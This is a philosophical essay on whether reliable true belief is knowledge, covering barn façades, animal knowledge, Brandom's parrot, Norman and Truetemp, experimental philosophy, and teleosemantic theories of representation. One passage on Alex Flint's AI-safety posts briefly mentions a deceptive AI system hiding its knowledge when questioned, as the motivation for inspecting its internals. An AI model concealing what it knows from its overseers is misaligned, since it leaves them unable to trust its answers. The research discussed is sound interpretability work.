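In ordinary countryside, Henry knows that he is seeing a barn on all of these theories, as long as we ignore far-fetched possibilities. Among façades, the answers also depend on what could have stood on the barn's site instead. In one case, the farmer nearly put up a façade there. In another, the farmer would never have allowed one, and without the barn the site would have been an empty field.

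| What the theory requires | Façades nearby, and almost one here | Façades nearby, but never one here |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable process | Knows, if the process is looking in good light | Knows, on the same assumption |
| A guarantee by laws of nature | Does not know | Depends on whether the farmer's refusal counts among the circumstances |
| No relevant perceptual equivalent | Does not know | Does not know, if façades down the road are relevant |
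| Belief caused by information | Does not know | Depends on whether the farmer's refusal counts as fixed |
| Nozick's conditions | Does not know | Knows |
| Safety | Does not know | Knows, unless beliefs about other buildings count |

Most people would see little difference between the two versions of the story, since Henry knows nothing about the farmer. That is a reason to doubt Nozick's theory, which implies that Henry knows in one version but not in the other. Pritchard's wider form of safety does better, because Henry might easily have pointed at a façade down the road and been wrong.

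But it is less clear that Henry lacks knowledge than that Smith does in Gettier's story about the job applicants. Smith's evidence had nothing to do with the coins that made his belief true, whereas Henry sees a barn and recognises it. Sosa himself later held that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge, which he called animal knowledge. If he was right, the barn case is no objection to the simple process theory.

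### Knowledge as animal researchers study it

Hilary Kornblith, in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), argues that philosophers shouldn't rely on such verdicts at all. People once had many mistaken ideas about gold, and learned what it was by studying samples rather than their concept of it. Kornblith thinks knowledge is a natural kind too, a group of things whose shared properties occur together for a reason, so that what we learn from some members holds for others. He says the science that studies it is cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds and behaviour in natural surroundings.

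The piping plover, a small ground-nesting shorebird, shows the kind of behaviour such researchers try to explain. When a predator comes near the nest, the plover may run off dragging a wing as if it were broken. It watches the predator as it goes, and if the predator doesn't follow, the plover may come back and try again. A natural explanation is that the plover wants to lead the predator away and has beliefs about where the predator is.

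Kornblith argues that we can explain why a particular plover ran to the left today just by citing what it believed, whether or not the belief was true. But to explain why plovers have the capacity to form such beliefs, he says that it reliably gives them true beliefs about things that matter to their survival, and that birds with such beliefs are better at meeting their needs. This second explanation relies on the category of reliably produced true belief, of a kind suited to what the animal needs in its environment, and Kornblith concludes that this is what knowledge is.

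An animal can have such knowledge without being able to give reasons for its beliefs or reflect on them. Kornblith thinks human knowledge belongs to the same kind. People can reflect on their beliefs, but he points to psychological research in which they confidently give false accounts of why they hold them. On his view, reflection is just another process that may or may not be reliable, and it can't be what turns a belief into knowledge.

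The step from reliable capacities to true beliefs seems to be the weakest. An opponent could accept all the research and say that tracking the intruder's position is enough to explain why the capacity evolved. Kornblith can reply that the plover combines information flexibly, in ways that are hard to describe without talking about beliefs. This reply is reasonable for plovers but much less convincing for a frog that snaps at anything small that moves.

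### The belief that remains

Goldman had already suggested that the concept of knowledge has its roots in animals' ability to tell predators from prey. He thought this explained why people are tempted to say that an automatic door "knows" someone is coming. The door has a "way of telling" whether something is in front of it, although nobody would say it has good evidence. But he presented this use of "knows" as a metaphor, and his conditions for literal knowledge include belief. Armstrong, Dretske, Nozick, Sosa and Kornblith also require belief. None of them counts a state that merely varies with the world as knowledge, because knowledge needs something that can be true or false.

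Ramsey tied the truth of a belief to the success of the actions it leads to. In MacTutor's summary, a chicken's belief that a caterpillar is poisonous is true if and only if the chicken benefits from not eating it. This offers a way to attribute beliefs to creatures that cannot speak, but not yet a way to determine how precise those beliefs are. A chicken that leaves a poisonous caterpillar alone would benefit equally whether it believed that the caterpillar was poisonous or only that it would taste bad.

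The same uncertainty applies to the frog's case. Suppose someone dangles scraps of paper over a pond where there are also flies, and the frog catches a real fly. If the frog believes that there is a fly, it is in much the same position as Henry among the façades, because it would have believed the same of the paper. If it believes only that something small is moving, the paper doesn't undermine its knowledge, because that belief would have been true of the paper too.

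## Reliable systems that seem not to know

Every theory in the previous section requires a knower to have a belief. It is hard to say what a frog believes, but a parrot can utter a sentence that would express a belief if a person said it, and still seem to know nothing. In other cases, a person clearly has a true belief from a reliable source, and many philosophers still deny that the person knows. Each case seems to lack something different.

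### A parrot that says "That's red"

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and at no other time. A person who said the same thing in the same circumstances would know that the thing was red, but hardly anyone would say that the parrot knows this. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, argues that the parrot doesn't understand what it is "saying". He thinks an utterance expresses a belief only if the speaker grasps the concepts in it, so the belief condition on knowledge already requires understanding.

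Brandom's account of understanding comes from Wilfrid Sellars, who held in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Someone who understands "red" can tell that a red thing isn't green, and that odd lighting is a reason to look again. Brandom gives the example of a twenty-month-old who walks into the living room and clearly says, "The house is on fire." The toddler doesn't know what he would be committing himself to. His seven-year-old sister could make a claim with the same words, because she knows that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence for it and that the family should flee if it is true.

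Applied to the parrot, the argument runs as follows:

1. Knowing that something is red requires believing that it is red.
2. Believing this requires the concept of red.
3. Having the concept requires being able to tell what would be a reason for calling something red, and what its being red would be a reason for.
4. The parrot cannot do this.
5. So the parrot does not know that anything is red.

Brandom accepts that someone who can generally give and ask for reasons may know a particular thing without having a reason to offer, so the chicken-sexer can still know which chicks are male. But he objects to philosophers he calls "gonzo externalists", who conclude from such cases that reasons have nothing to do with knowledge. Sellars was stricter than Brandom. He thought that people's reports of what they see count as knowledge only if they also know that their reports are reliable signs of how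 things are.

The claim about what it takes to have a concept is the most open to doubt, because it seems to deny beliefs to every animal without language. Brandom accepts this, and says that animals have at most "beliefs*" and "knowledge*", states that resemble ours in being reliable responses to the world. But Kornblith's plover goes back and tries again when the predator doesn't pursue it, which looks like a practical grasp of what follows from what. Brandom would say that reasons depend on a social practice in which people hold one another to their claims. Making an assertion does seem to depend on such a practice, but it is much less obvious that having a belief does.

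The parrot is also a slightly unfair example, because its trainer has taught it to make a sound that may have little to do with what it believes. The bird may still believe there are seeds in its bowl. The case shows that a reliable verbal response need not express a belief, but it doesn't show that parrots have no beliefs.

### An answer that feels like a guess

Unlike the parrot, Radford's quiz-taker understands his answers, but he thinks he is guessing and may not believe them. If he knows the dates anyway, a lack of belief isn't enough to show that the parrot doesn't know.

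Philosophers disagreed about this case for years. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, presented a version of it to people on a university campus in Wisconsin. In their story, Kate has studied the year of Queen Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her history exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and can't recall the year. She decides she has to guess and writes "1603", which is correct.

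They wrote four more stories in which people fail to act or think in line with what they have learned:

- A driver has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly heads towards it.
- A professor has good evidence that student athletes are as able as her other students but treats them as less intelligent.
- A woman who has just watched a horror film about creatures hatching in taps shouts when her friend turns one on.
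- A husband dismisses abundant evidence of his wife's affair.

Each participant read one story and was asked either whether the person knew the fact or whether the person believed it. Thirty people answered each version. Of those asked about knowledge, 87% said Kate knew the date, but only 37% of those asked about belief said she believed it. The gap was also large for the professor (63% and 23%) and the film-watcher (83% and 30%). It was smaller, and not statistically significant, for the driver (67% and 50%) and the husband (87% and 67%).

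One possible explanation is that people avoid saying "believes" when they could make the stronger claim that someone knows. But in a control version where Kate wrote the wrong year, so that nobody could say she knew it, only 27% of participants said that she believed it. Another control is a problem for the study, because 77% of participants said yes when asked whether Kate "thought" that Elizabeth died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some participants took "think" to mean "guess". That is possible, but "think" is also the ordinary word for much of what philosophers call belief.

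Their own explanation draws on Gilbert Ryle. They suggest that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air even if she doesn't succeed on most attempts. Similarly, Kate may have the capacity to produce the date but for the moment lack the tendency to rely on it.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, asked the same participants both questions about Kate, and 18 out of 35 said that she knew the date and did not believe it. This rules out comparing different groups of people as the source of the original result. But they think that Kate believes it in the sense that matters. People have many beliefs while asleep, because the information is stored and available to them. Kate's panic temporarily stops her from using the stored information in the normal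 way, just as careful packaging stops a fragile glass from breaking when someone knocks it. They report that when they worded the questions to bring out this sense of belief, people's answers were consistent with the view that knowledge requires belief.

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood ran four further studies in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)* (2012) and argued that philosophers should stop taking that view for granted. Rose and Schaffer's reply still seems persuasive about Kate, since losing confidence for a minute is not much like changing one's mind. But it relies on a rather thin notion of belief, which will matter again for language models.

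Whichever side is right, Kate's case doesn't support the claim that the parrot knows. Nobody doubts that Kate understands her answer. She learned a fact about a queen, and once she calmed down she could use it to reject a story in which Elizabeth opened a theatre in 1610. The parrot has learned only when to make a certain sound, without understanding it.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In 1980, Laurence BonJour argued that a true belief from a reliable source can fail to be knowledge even when the person fully understands it. He imagines Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but he has no other evidence about where the President is.

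BonJour had first described clairvoyants who ignore evidence against their beliefs or their powers. One of them trusts her clairvoyance despite apparently excellent evidence that the President is in Washington. A reliabilist can easily say that such people are wrong to ignore their evidence, but Norman has no such evidence.

Spelled out, BonJour's argument is roughly this:

1. Norman's belief is true, and he formed it by a reliable process.
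2. He has no reason he can access for thinking that it is true, and none for thinking that he has a reliable way to tell.
3. It is irresponsible to hold a belief without any such reason.
4. A belief that someone holds irresponsibly is not justified.
5. Knowledge requires justification.
6. So Norman does not know where the President is, and a true belief from a reliable process is not always knowledge.

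To show that the belief is irresponsible, BonJour asks whether Norman thinks he is clairvoyant. If he does, he thinks so for no reason. If he doesn't, the belief about the President should seem to him no better than a hunch, and it is odd that he holds on to it. BonJour also supposes that Norman has some ordinary evidence, though not enough for knowledge, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet a large sum on where one of the two men was, it would surely be more reasonable to bet on the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance is more reliable than that evidence.

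Keith Lehrer published a similar case in 1990 that involves no supernatural power. A surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature around him and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Mr Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts these thoughts without reflection and never checks them against a thermometer. Lehrer holds that when Mr Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, he doesn't know that it is.

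Mr Truetemp, unlike the kitchen thermometer, has a belief about the temperature and understands what it means. If he still doesn't know the temperature, adding a belief to a reliable instrument is not enough for knowledge.

### How reliabilists reply

Some reliabilists agree that Norman doesn't know but deny that this is because he lacks accessible grounds. Goldman's 1979 theory already allowed for another explanation, that a defeater can take away the justification a belief would otherwise have. On his theory, a belief is not justified if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led them to give it up.

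Goldman applied this to Norman in 1986. He argued that Norman should have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed himself forming inexplicable beliefs that later turned out to be correct. Since he has not, he should conclude that he is not clairvoyant and drop the belief about the President. Mr Truetemp has even more reason to be suspicious, because he has noticed something odd about his thoughts, but he has not looked into it.

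This probably explains much of the unease about both cases, since readers have plenty of evidence against clairvoyance and it takes some effort to imagine having none. But a dog with the same power, reliably sensing where its owner is, couldn't go through Goldman's reasoning, and so would have no defeater of this kind. The reply therefore has the strange consequence that the dog, if it has beliefs at all, might know where its owner is by a power that gives Norman no knowledge. A reliabilist may accept this consequence, since we expect more of people than of dogs.

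John Greco replies that a reliable process produces knowledge only if it belongs to the person's cognitive character, the set of stable abilities with which they form beliefs. These abilities must be integrated, meaning they work together and can correct one another. For example, people trust their eyesight less in the dark, and if a stick looks bent in water, they can feel that it is straight. Mr Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature come from a device that works with none of his other abilities, so the surgeon deserves most of the credit for their accuracy.

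People who hear with cochlear implants learn all sorts of things by listening, so the artificial origin of the ability can't be what matters. Greco's view explains the difference well, because implant users combine what they hear with what they see and remember. But Norman may have been clairvoyant since birth, and BonJour doesn't say how the power interacts with the rest of Norman's mind. Suppose that after a year Mr Truetemp chooses his clothes by his thoughts about the temperature, and no longer trusts those thoughts when he has a fever. His ability is then much better integrated, even if he has never considered whether it is reliable. Greco's view suggests that he may now know the temperature, but he still has no reason that would satisfy an internalist.

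A bolder reply is that Norman and Mr Truetemp already know. Kornblith holds that animals know things without being able to defend their beliefs, and someone who agrees can say that Norman has been unreasonable but knows anyway. The comparison that defenders often make between Norman and the chicken-sexer is weaker than it looks, because a trainee who sorts chicks usually finds out which of her answers were right. She therefore has good evidence that she can sort them, even if she doesn't know how she does it, whereas Norman has no such evidence of his ability.

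### What people say about Truetemp

The argument against reliabilism depends partly on readers agreeing that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people's answers depended on which stories they had read first. In their version, a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles so that he always estimates the temperature correctly. Participants rated the claim that Charles knew it was 71 degrees in his room from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

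Some participants had first read about a chemistry professor who learns from a leading journal that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas, a clear case of knowledge. Others had first read about a man who has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and happens to be right. Agreement that Charles knew was lower after the professor case and higher after the coin case. Swain and her colleagues concluded that philosophers shouldn't use verdicts on Truetemp as evidence against reliabilism, and that the same problem might affect other thought experiments.

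The effect has not held up well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reported failed attempts to repeat it. Researchers then ran three more experiments with nearly 3,000 participants in total. The first used the original story and scale. The second used the same story with a yes-or-no question, as a 2010 experiment had. The third used a yes-or-no question with a story very close to Lehrer's.

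| Experiment | Truetemp alone | After a clear case of knowledge | After a clear case of no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2008 study, average rating | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Larger repeat, average rating | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Falling rock, share saying he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Implanted device, share saying he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

The order of the stories made almost no difference in the repeat of the original study. In the yes-or-no version of the falling-rock story, many more people said that Charles knew after reading about the coin. The 2010 experiment had found a similar gap between people who read about the coin and people who read about the professor. But the story closest to Lehrer's showed no significant effect of order, so the effect in the falling-rock story may have been a fluke or may depend on the wording.

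Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that two decades of data indicate that philosophical judgements in general are stable. If he is right, the 2008 result gives little reason to distrust people's judgements about cases. But stable judgements can still be wrong, since people could give the same wrong answer whatever order the cases come in, much as the kitchen thermometer reads three degrees too high every time.

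A bigger problem for Lehrer is that many people disagree with him. When participants read the story closest to his without reading another case first, 61% said that the man knew the temperature. That story states that the process is reliable, which may have encouraged this answer, and only 39% said that the man in the falling rock story knew. Still, these figures are not evidence that most people find it obvious that Mr Truetemp lacks knowledge.

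Philosophers could say that their training makes them better judges of such cases. *The influence of philosophical training on the evaluation of philosophical cases* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel, 2023) calls this response the expertise defense. Philosophers would have to show that training improves people's judgement and doesn't merely teach them the usual answer. Until someone shows this, internalists would do better to rely on BonJour's argument about responsibility than on the verdict alone. This is harder, because reliabilists can deny that knowledge requires holding a belief responsibly.

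### A view of one's own reliability

Ernest Sosa tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. He compares believing to archery. A skilful shot may still hit the target by luck, for instance if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. A better shot hits the target because of the archer's skill. Similarly, Sosa says that someone has animal knowledge if their belief is true because of a reliable ability. Reflective knowledge also requires a justified view that the ability is reliable.

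On this account, Norman may have animal knowledge of where the President is, if his clairvoyance counts as his own ability. He has no reflective knowledge, because he has no view of how reliable his clairvoyance is. This would explain why people are drawn to opposite verdicts about him. The chicken-sexer who knows her track record can have both kinds of knowledge, even if she can't say what she is responding to.

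For Sosa, a person with reflective knowledge has both a belief and a view about their own reliability in forming it. That view can rest on a reliable ability without reflective knowledge of that ability too, which avoids an endless regress of further views. Kornblith finds this puzzling, because if reliability is enough to make the view a good one, it is unclear why the original belief needs anything more.

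His other objection is that reflecting on our beliefs improves their reliability less than people suppose. In a well-known example from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have affected their choice. Someone who reflected on such a choice might become more confident in it without discovering what had caused it.

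Reflecting on beliefs can add little to their reliability. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 of their beliefs, of which 900 are true. If they approve 95% of the true beliefs and 85% of the false ones, they will keep 855 true beliefs and 85 false ones, so the proportion of true beliefs will rise only from 90% to about 91%. If they approved just 20% of the false beliefs, it would rise to about 98%. The value of reflection therefore depends on whether it catches mistakes that the original process let through, and it will often fail to do so if the same biases affect both.

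Kornblith's objection is therefore strongest against introspection. Mr Truetemp could properly test his ability by writing down his thoughts about the temperature for a week and comparing them with a thermometer. But this sort of checking isn't limited to people who reflect. An animal that stops responding to a misleading sound has also corrected itself from experience, without forming any view of its own reliability. Sosa could still say that reflective knowledge is valuable because people who have it can explain why others should trust them. That seems true, but it is a different advantage from being right more often, and it doesn't show that animals know any less about what they track.

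The table compares what the subjects of these cases have and lack. The chicken-sexer is the one who has learned from seeing her results.

| Case | Grasps the concept | Has the belief | Ability is integrated | Has accessible grounds | Has a justified view of own reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot saying "That's red" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kate in her exam | Yes | Disputed | Yes, but panic interferes | Not for the date, while she panics | No, she thinks she is guessing |
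| Norman | Yes | Yes | The story doesn't say | No | No |
| Mr Truetemp | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mr Truetemp after a year of use | Yes | Yes | Largely | No | No |
| Chicken-sexer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Her record of success | Yes |

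## Carrying information about something and representing it

In most temperate forests, a tree adds one ring to its trunk each year, so the number of rings tracks its age. In a severe drought some trees add no ring, and a forester who counts 80 rings may conclude that an 81-year-old tree is 80. The mistake is the forester's. The rings carry information about the tree's age without representing it as any particular age, so they can't misrepresent it.

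The forester's belief, by contrast, is about the tree's age even though it is false. If knowledge requires belief, a frog or a machine can know something only if it has a state that, like the forester's belief, can be about something even when false, rather than just carrying information as the rings do. Many philosophers think content comes from information plus something else, but they disagree about what else is needed.

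### Looking for knowledge in a physical system

In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts written with AI safety in mind, Alex Flint tried to define knowledge without first assuming that anything has beliefs. He asked what it would mean, physically, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. He wanted to find out what an AI system knows by examining its insides, because a deceptive system might hide its knowledge when questioned. In a comment on the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, he says that he would consider switching off his robot vacuum cleaner if it had unexpectedly acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, but would worry less if it had only stored some videos of people.

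He first considered resemblance. If we found a chart on an old sailing ship and its lines matched the nearby coast more closely each day, we would say that knowledge was accumulating on board. But a computer can store the same chart in memory cells that look nothing like a coast. Whether the cells hold a chart depends on how the computer encodes it, and we can't tell that from a single snapshot of the cells.

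Mutual information avoids this problem because it is measured across many runs of the same system. In Flint's example, a shipping container holds a computer with a camera, programmed to find a certain object and store its location. We run the system many times, moving the object each time, and record the computer's final physical state. If that state varies with the object's location, the two share mutual information, however the computer encodes the location.

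The light that reaches the camera from the object also falls on the computer's casing. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the exact microscopic state of the casing will also vary with the object's location. If knowledge is measured by shared information, the casing might know as much about where the object is as the computer inside it. The traces in the casing are much more fragile, and a slightly less precise measurement would miss them, but that affects how easily someone could recover the information, not how much of it there is. Another difficulty is that a rock would know itself perfectly, because everything shares all of its information with itself.

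Flint next tried to exclude the casing with what he calls a digital abstraction layer. This sorts a system's exact physical states into groups, so that knowing the system's current group is enough to predict its next one. For example, many arrangements of electrons in a memory cell count as "high" and many others as "low", and we can predict a computer's next step from the highs and lows alone. On this proposal, only information carried by such groups counts as knowledge. The casing presumably has no groups that carry information about the object.

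The counterexample is a machine that only records everything its camera captures. It carries at least as much information about a room as a machine that uses the same images to work out where the walls are and then deletes the images. Building a model from stored images cannot add information about the room, because it involves no new observations. Yet the model seems a better example of knowledge than hours of unexamined video.

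The last proposal, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is that knowledge is whatever makes effective action possible. Flint imagines two computer-driven go-karts approaching a right-hand bend. One uses a camera to work out the shape of the bend and prepares to turn. The other drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course a little. At the last moment, we freeze the world and swap the bend for a left-hand one. The kart with the camera will now do worse than if the bend had been left-hand all along, because it has already prepared to turn right. The other kart will do exactly as well as before. Flint suggests measuring a system's knowledge by how much its performance suffers from many such swaps. A kart that bumps into walls while recording video would score zero, so this test handles the previous counterexample.

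It also picks up some errors that mutual information misses. Suppose the camera's image were reversed, so that the kart prepared for a left-hand bend whenever a right-hand one was coming. The kart's states would carry just as much information about the track, but the swap would now improve its driving.

In the counterexample to this proposal, the crew of another sailing ship draws an accurate chart, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. Nobody's actions ever depend on the chart, so by this test there was no knowledge on board, which Flint thinks would be a strange conclusion. Charlie Steiner suggests in a comment that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect charts to be legible to someone. This seems right, but it means that to recognise a chart we have to know something about its possible readers as well as the paper and the coast.

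### Whether a basic definition is enough

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, replied to Flint that it might be better to start with a very basic definition of knowledge and build up from it. He suggested that knowing about something is just sharing mutual information with it, so the casing does know, in a thin sense, where the object is. Richer kinds of knowledge would depend on what the information is useful for. Information is accessible with respect to a goal if it makes a system better at achieving that goal. A noise in the street may slightly rearrange some of a sleeper's cells, but the information isn't accessible if this makes no difference to anything the sleeper can do.

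This choice of words is harmless and avoids a fruitless argument about casings and rocks. But the original problem remains, because we now need to say what it means for a system to have a goal, as Flint pointed out. Usefulness also doesn't explain error. The kitchen thermometer with the slipped scale is useful to the cook, but Demski's basic definition doesn't imply that its readings are false.

Demski later came to think that meaning needs a different explanation. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), he points out that mutual information is symmetric, so a coast carries as much information about a chart as the chart does about the coast. Yet the chart is about the coast and not vice versa, which he explains by the fact that the mapmaker adjusted the chart to fit the coast. He holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. On this view, the chart on the sunken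 ship has a meaning because of how the crew made it, even though nobody will ever use it. Demski's view is a version of teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers have been developing since the 1980s.

### Functions and consumers

Those philosophers were partly trying to explain how a state can be wrong about something. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) gives the example of someone who sees a wallaby and takes it for a kangaroo. If both animals cause the same state, the simple theory implies that the state means "kangaroo or wallaby", so the person is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

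Teleosemantics appeals to functions to distinguish representing something from merely carrying information about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of these theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, so a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Tree rings have functions too, such as carrying water, but showing the tree's age to foresters isn't one of them.

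Fred Dretske came to hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On Dretske's 1988 account, as Mendelovici describes it, a state can acquire this function through learning. A feature of the world sets off the state, the state leads to behaviour that brings a reward, and the reward strengthens the link between the state and the behaviour. The state then has the function of indicating that feature, and can later fail to indicate it.

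The consumer, the system that uses a representation, is central to Ruth Millikan's theory. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) describes one of her examples, a beaver that splashes its tail on the water to signal danger. The beavers that take cover are the signal's consumers. Taking cover has the function of avoiding danger, and it can do that in the normal way only if there is danger to avoid. So a splash means that there is danger at that place and time, and a splash without danger is false.

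On this theory, a representation doesn't have to be true very often. The predator alarm described earlier was false two times out of three, but it still means that a predator is near if running away at the sound helped the animal's ancestors only when there was a predator. A theory on which a signal means whatever usually accompanies it would give the wrong result, because this alarm usually sounds when no predator is near.

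Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea also give functions a central role. Neander argued that the content of a simple perceptual state depends on what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Shea starts with the things an organism or machine reliably does because selection or learning has favoured them, and asks which correlations between its inner states and the world explain how it does them.

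### What the frog's state means

In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies or other insects, and these were food. The visual state that makes a frog snap therefore carried information about small dark moving things, about insects and about food. These are the three most obvious candidates for what the state represents, and it would be true on different occasions depending on which is right.

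| What makes the frog snap | "There is a fly" | "There is food" | "There is a small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | False | True | True |
| A scrap of dark paper on a string | False | False | True |
| An electrode in its visual system | False | False | False |

The table leaves out a frog that starves among motionless flies. The state never occurs in that case, so the frog misses the flies without misrepresenting anything.

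The most natural description, "fly", is hard to defend because frogs gain as much from eating other insects. Millikan's theory supports "food", since the tongue and stomach can do their job only if what the frog catches is nutritious. The frog is therefore wrong about the paper. Neander's theory supports "small dark moving thing", since the visual system's function is to pick out such things. This makes the frog right about the paper, even though the paper isn't food. Shea's approach also seems to support "food", because the frog's response to small dark things explains how it feeds itself only if those things are edible.

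Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot settle which property the frog represents. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the pond was food, frogs that snapped at small dark moving things and frogs that snapped at food would have done equally well. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that the two properties still played different roles in the frog's evolutionary history. The darkness and movement triggered the snapping, and the nutrients kept frogs alive. This is a good reply, but it leaves open which of the two roles determines content.

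There may be no single right answer to what the frog's eye represents. A scientist explaining why frogs snap at paper will say that the eye worked perfectly and detected a small dark thing. Someone explaining why frogs have such eyes will mention food. The frog's behaviour gives little reason to prefer either description. If frogs learned to ignore paper after a few mouthfuls, there would be more reason to say that they had been mistaken.

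Another worry about teleosemantics is that it makes content depend on the past. Suppose a perfect copy of a living person, called Swampman, forms by chance out of matter in a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, so his states have no functions, and a strictly historical theory implies that he has no thoughts about anything. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers counting a state as optimised because of its present structure, whatever its origin. That would give Swampman thoughts, but it would also give a meaning to gas particles that happened to drift into the shape "1+1=2". David Papineau replies that teleosemantics, like the claim that water is H2O, is about the actual world and doesn't have to cover imaginary cases. This seems reasonable for frogs, since they do have an evolutionary history.

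### Wrong in the same way every time

Teleosemantics can explain how a frog is occasionally wrong. But Mendelovici argues that no theory that derives content from tracking, including teleosemantics, can properly explain how a creature might be wrong in the same way every time.

She compares this kind of error to a fault in tests. A test is reliable if it gives similar results each time the same person takes it, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The SAT, an American college admissions test, gives consistent scores, but some critics say it predicts college performance poorly. If they are right, the SAT is reliable but not valid, though its scores still track something, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income.

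In her later paper, Mendelovici says that a representation of some property reliably misrepresents for a creature if and only if:

1. it represents that property;
2. whenever the creature uses it to attribute the property to something, the attribution is false; and
3. these attributions reliably occur together with some type of condition in the world.

Her original definition required only that most of the attributions be false. The philosopher Marc Artiga pointed out that this might include danger signals with many false alarms, so she changed it. Under the new definition, the predator alarm doesn't count because it is sometimes right.

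Mendelovici's main example is colour. Some philosophers think that objects reflect light in different ways but nothing is really coloured, so a ripe tomato doesn't have the redness it seems to have. If they are right, people make the same mistake every time they see a tomato as red, even though the experience still tracks how its surface reflects light. In this paper, Mendelovici argues only that a theory of content shouldn't rule this view out, not that the view is true.

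Her argument begins with the fact that such mistakes can be useful. If someone's car always looks red to them, they can find it in a car park by looking for something red, even if nothing is. Similarly, sugar and many poisons may have no such properties as sweetness and bitterness, but a creature that always misrepresents them in these two ways can still eat one and avoid the other. What matters is that different things seem different and the same things seem the same. For a theory on which usefulness fixes content, the argument then runs as follows:

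1. A state that is wrong in the same way every time can be useful because of what it tracks.
2. On the theory, a state represents whatever it tracks when it is useful.
3. So the state represents what it tracks, and is true after all.

Teleosemantics leaves a little more room for reliable misrepresentation, because it ties what a state represents to what was useful for a creature's ancestors, and circumstances can change. For example, objects might have been coloured in the distant past and since lost their colours, so that our experiences now misrepresent them. This explanation is odd, and even then the error wouldn't last. Once natural selection had favoured the experiences for tracking the way surfaces reflect light, they would represent that instead, and later generations would be right. Mendelovici calls a case clean if it has the features that reliable misrepresentation would usually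 have, such as being useful and stable over generations, and teleosemantics allows only unclean cases.

Fodor's own theory explains what a thought is about by which of its causal connections depend on others. A fat horse in the distance may make someone think "cow", but only because cows do. Cows would still make them think it if horses never did, so the thought is about cows. To allow for reliable misrepresentation of colour, Fodor would have to say that the effect of reflected light on our experience depends in this way on the effect of real redness, which on this view doesn't exist. It is much simpler to say that reflected light causes the experience by itself.

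All these theories have the same difficulty. They allow a state to be false only if something else has gone wrong too, such as the frog's surroundings being unusual or its eye being damaged. But in a world without colours, someone who sees a tomato as red is in a false state even if their eyes and surroundings are normal.

### Artiga's defence and Mendelovici's answer

Artiga, whose 2013 reply Mendelovici quotes, agrees that teleosemantics rules out clean cases but asks why that should be a problem. According to the theory, a state represents whatever feature of the world explains the selection of the mechanism that produces it, so any feature that explains the selection is represented. He suggests that anyone who objects to this is only objecting to what the theory says.

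Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable however directly it follows, and she gives two reasons for thinking that this one is. One is psychological. People can tell things apart by how heavy they feel, but they may also wrongly infer that something hard to lift on Earth would be hard to lift on the Moon. A possible explanation is that they perceive heaviness as belonging to the object itself, when they are tracking a relation between the object and the Earth. Artiga replies that teleosemantics can give explanations of this kind because it allows unclean cases. Mendelovici points out that it can do so only until selection has had time to act, and nothing about the explanation suggests such a limit.

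Mendelovici's metaphysical objection is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that things exist. If we represent colours, and our colour experiences are useful in the right way, it follows that something is or was coloured. But people don't normally settle whether something exists by examining their own experiences and checking that they are useful. Artiga finds the inference harmless, because for a teleosemanticist it means only that if a property explained the selection of a mechanism, that property existed. Mendelovici compares this to a theory on which she imagines something if and only if it is true, which would let her infer that whatever she imagines is true. A defender could reply that this means only that whatever is true is true, but that would not remove the worry.

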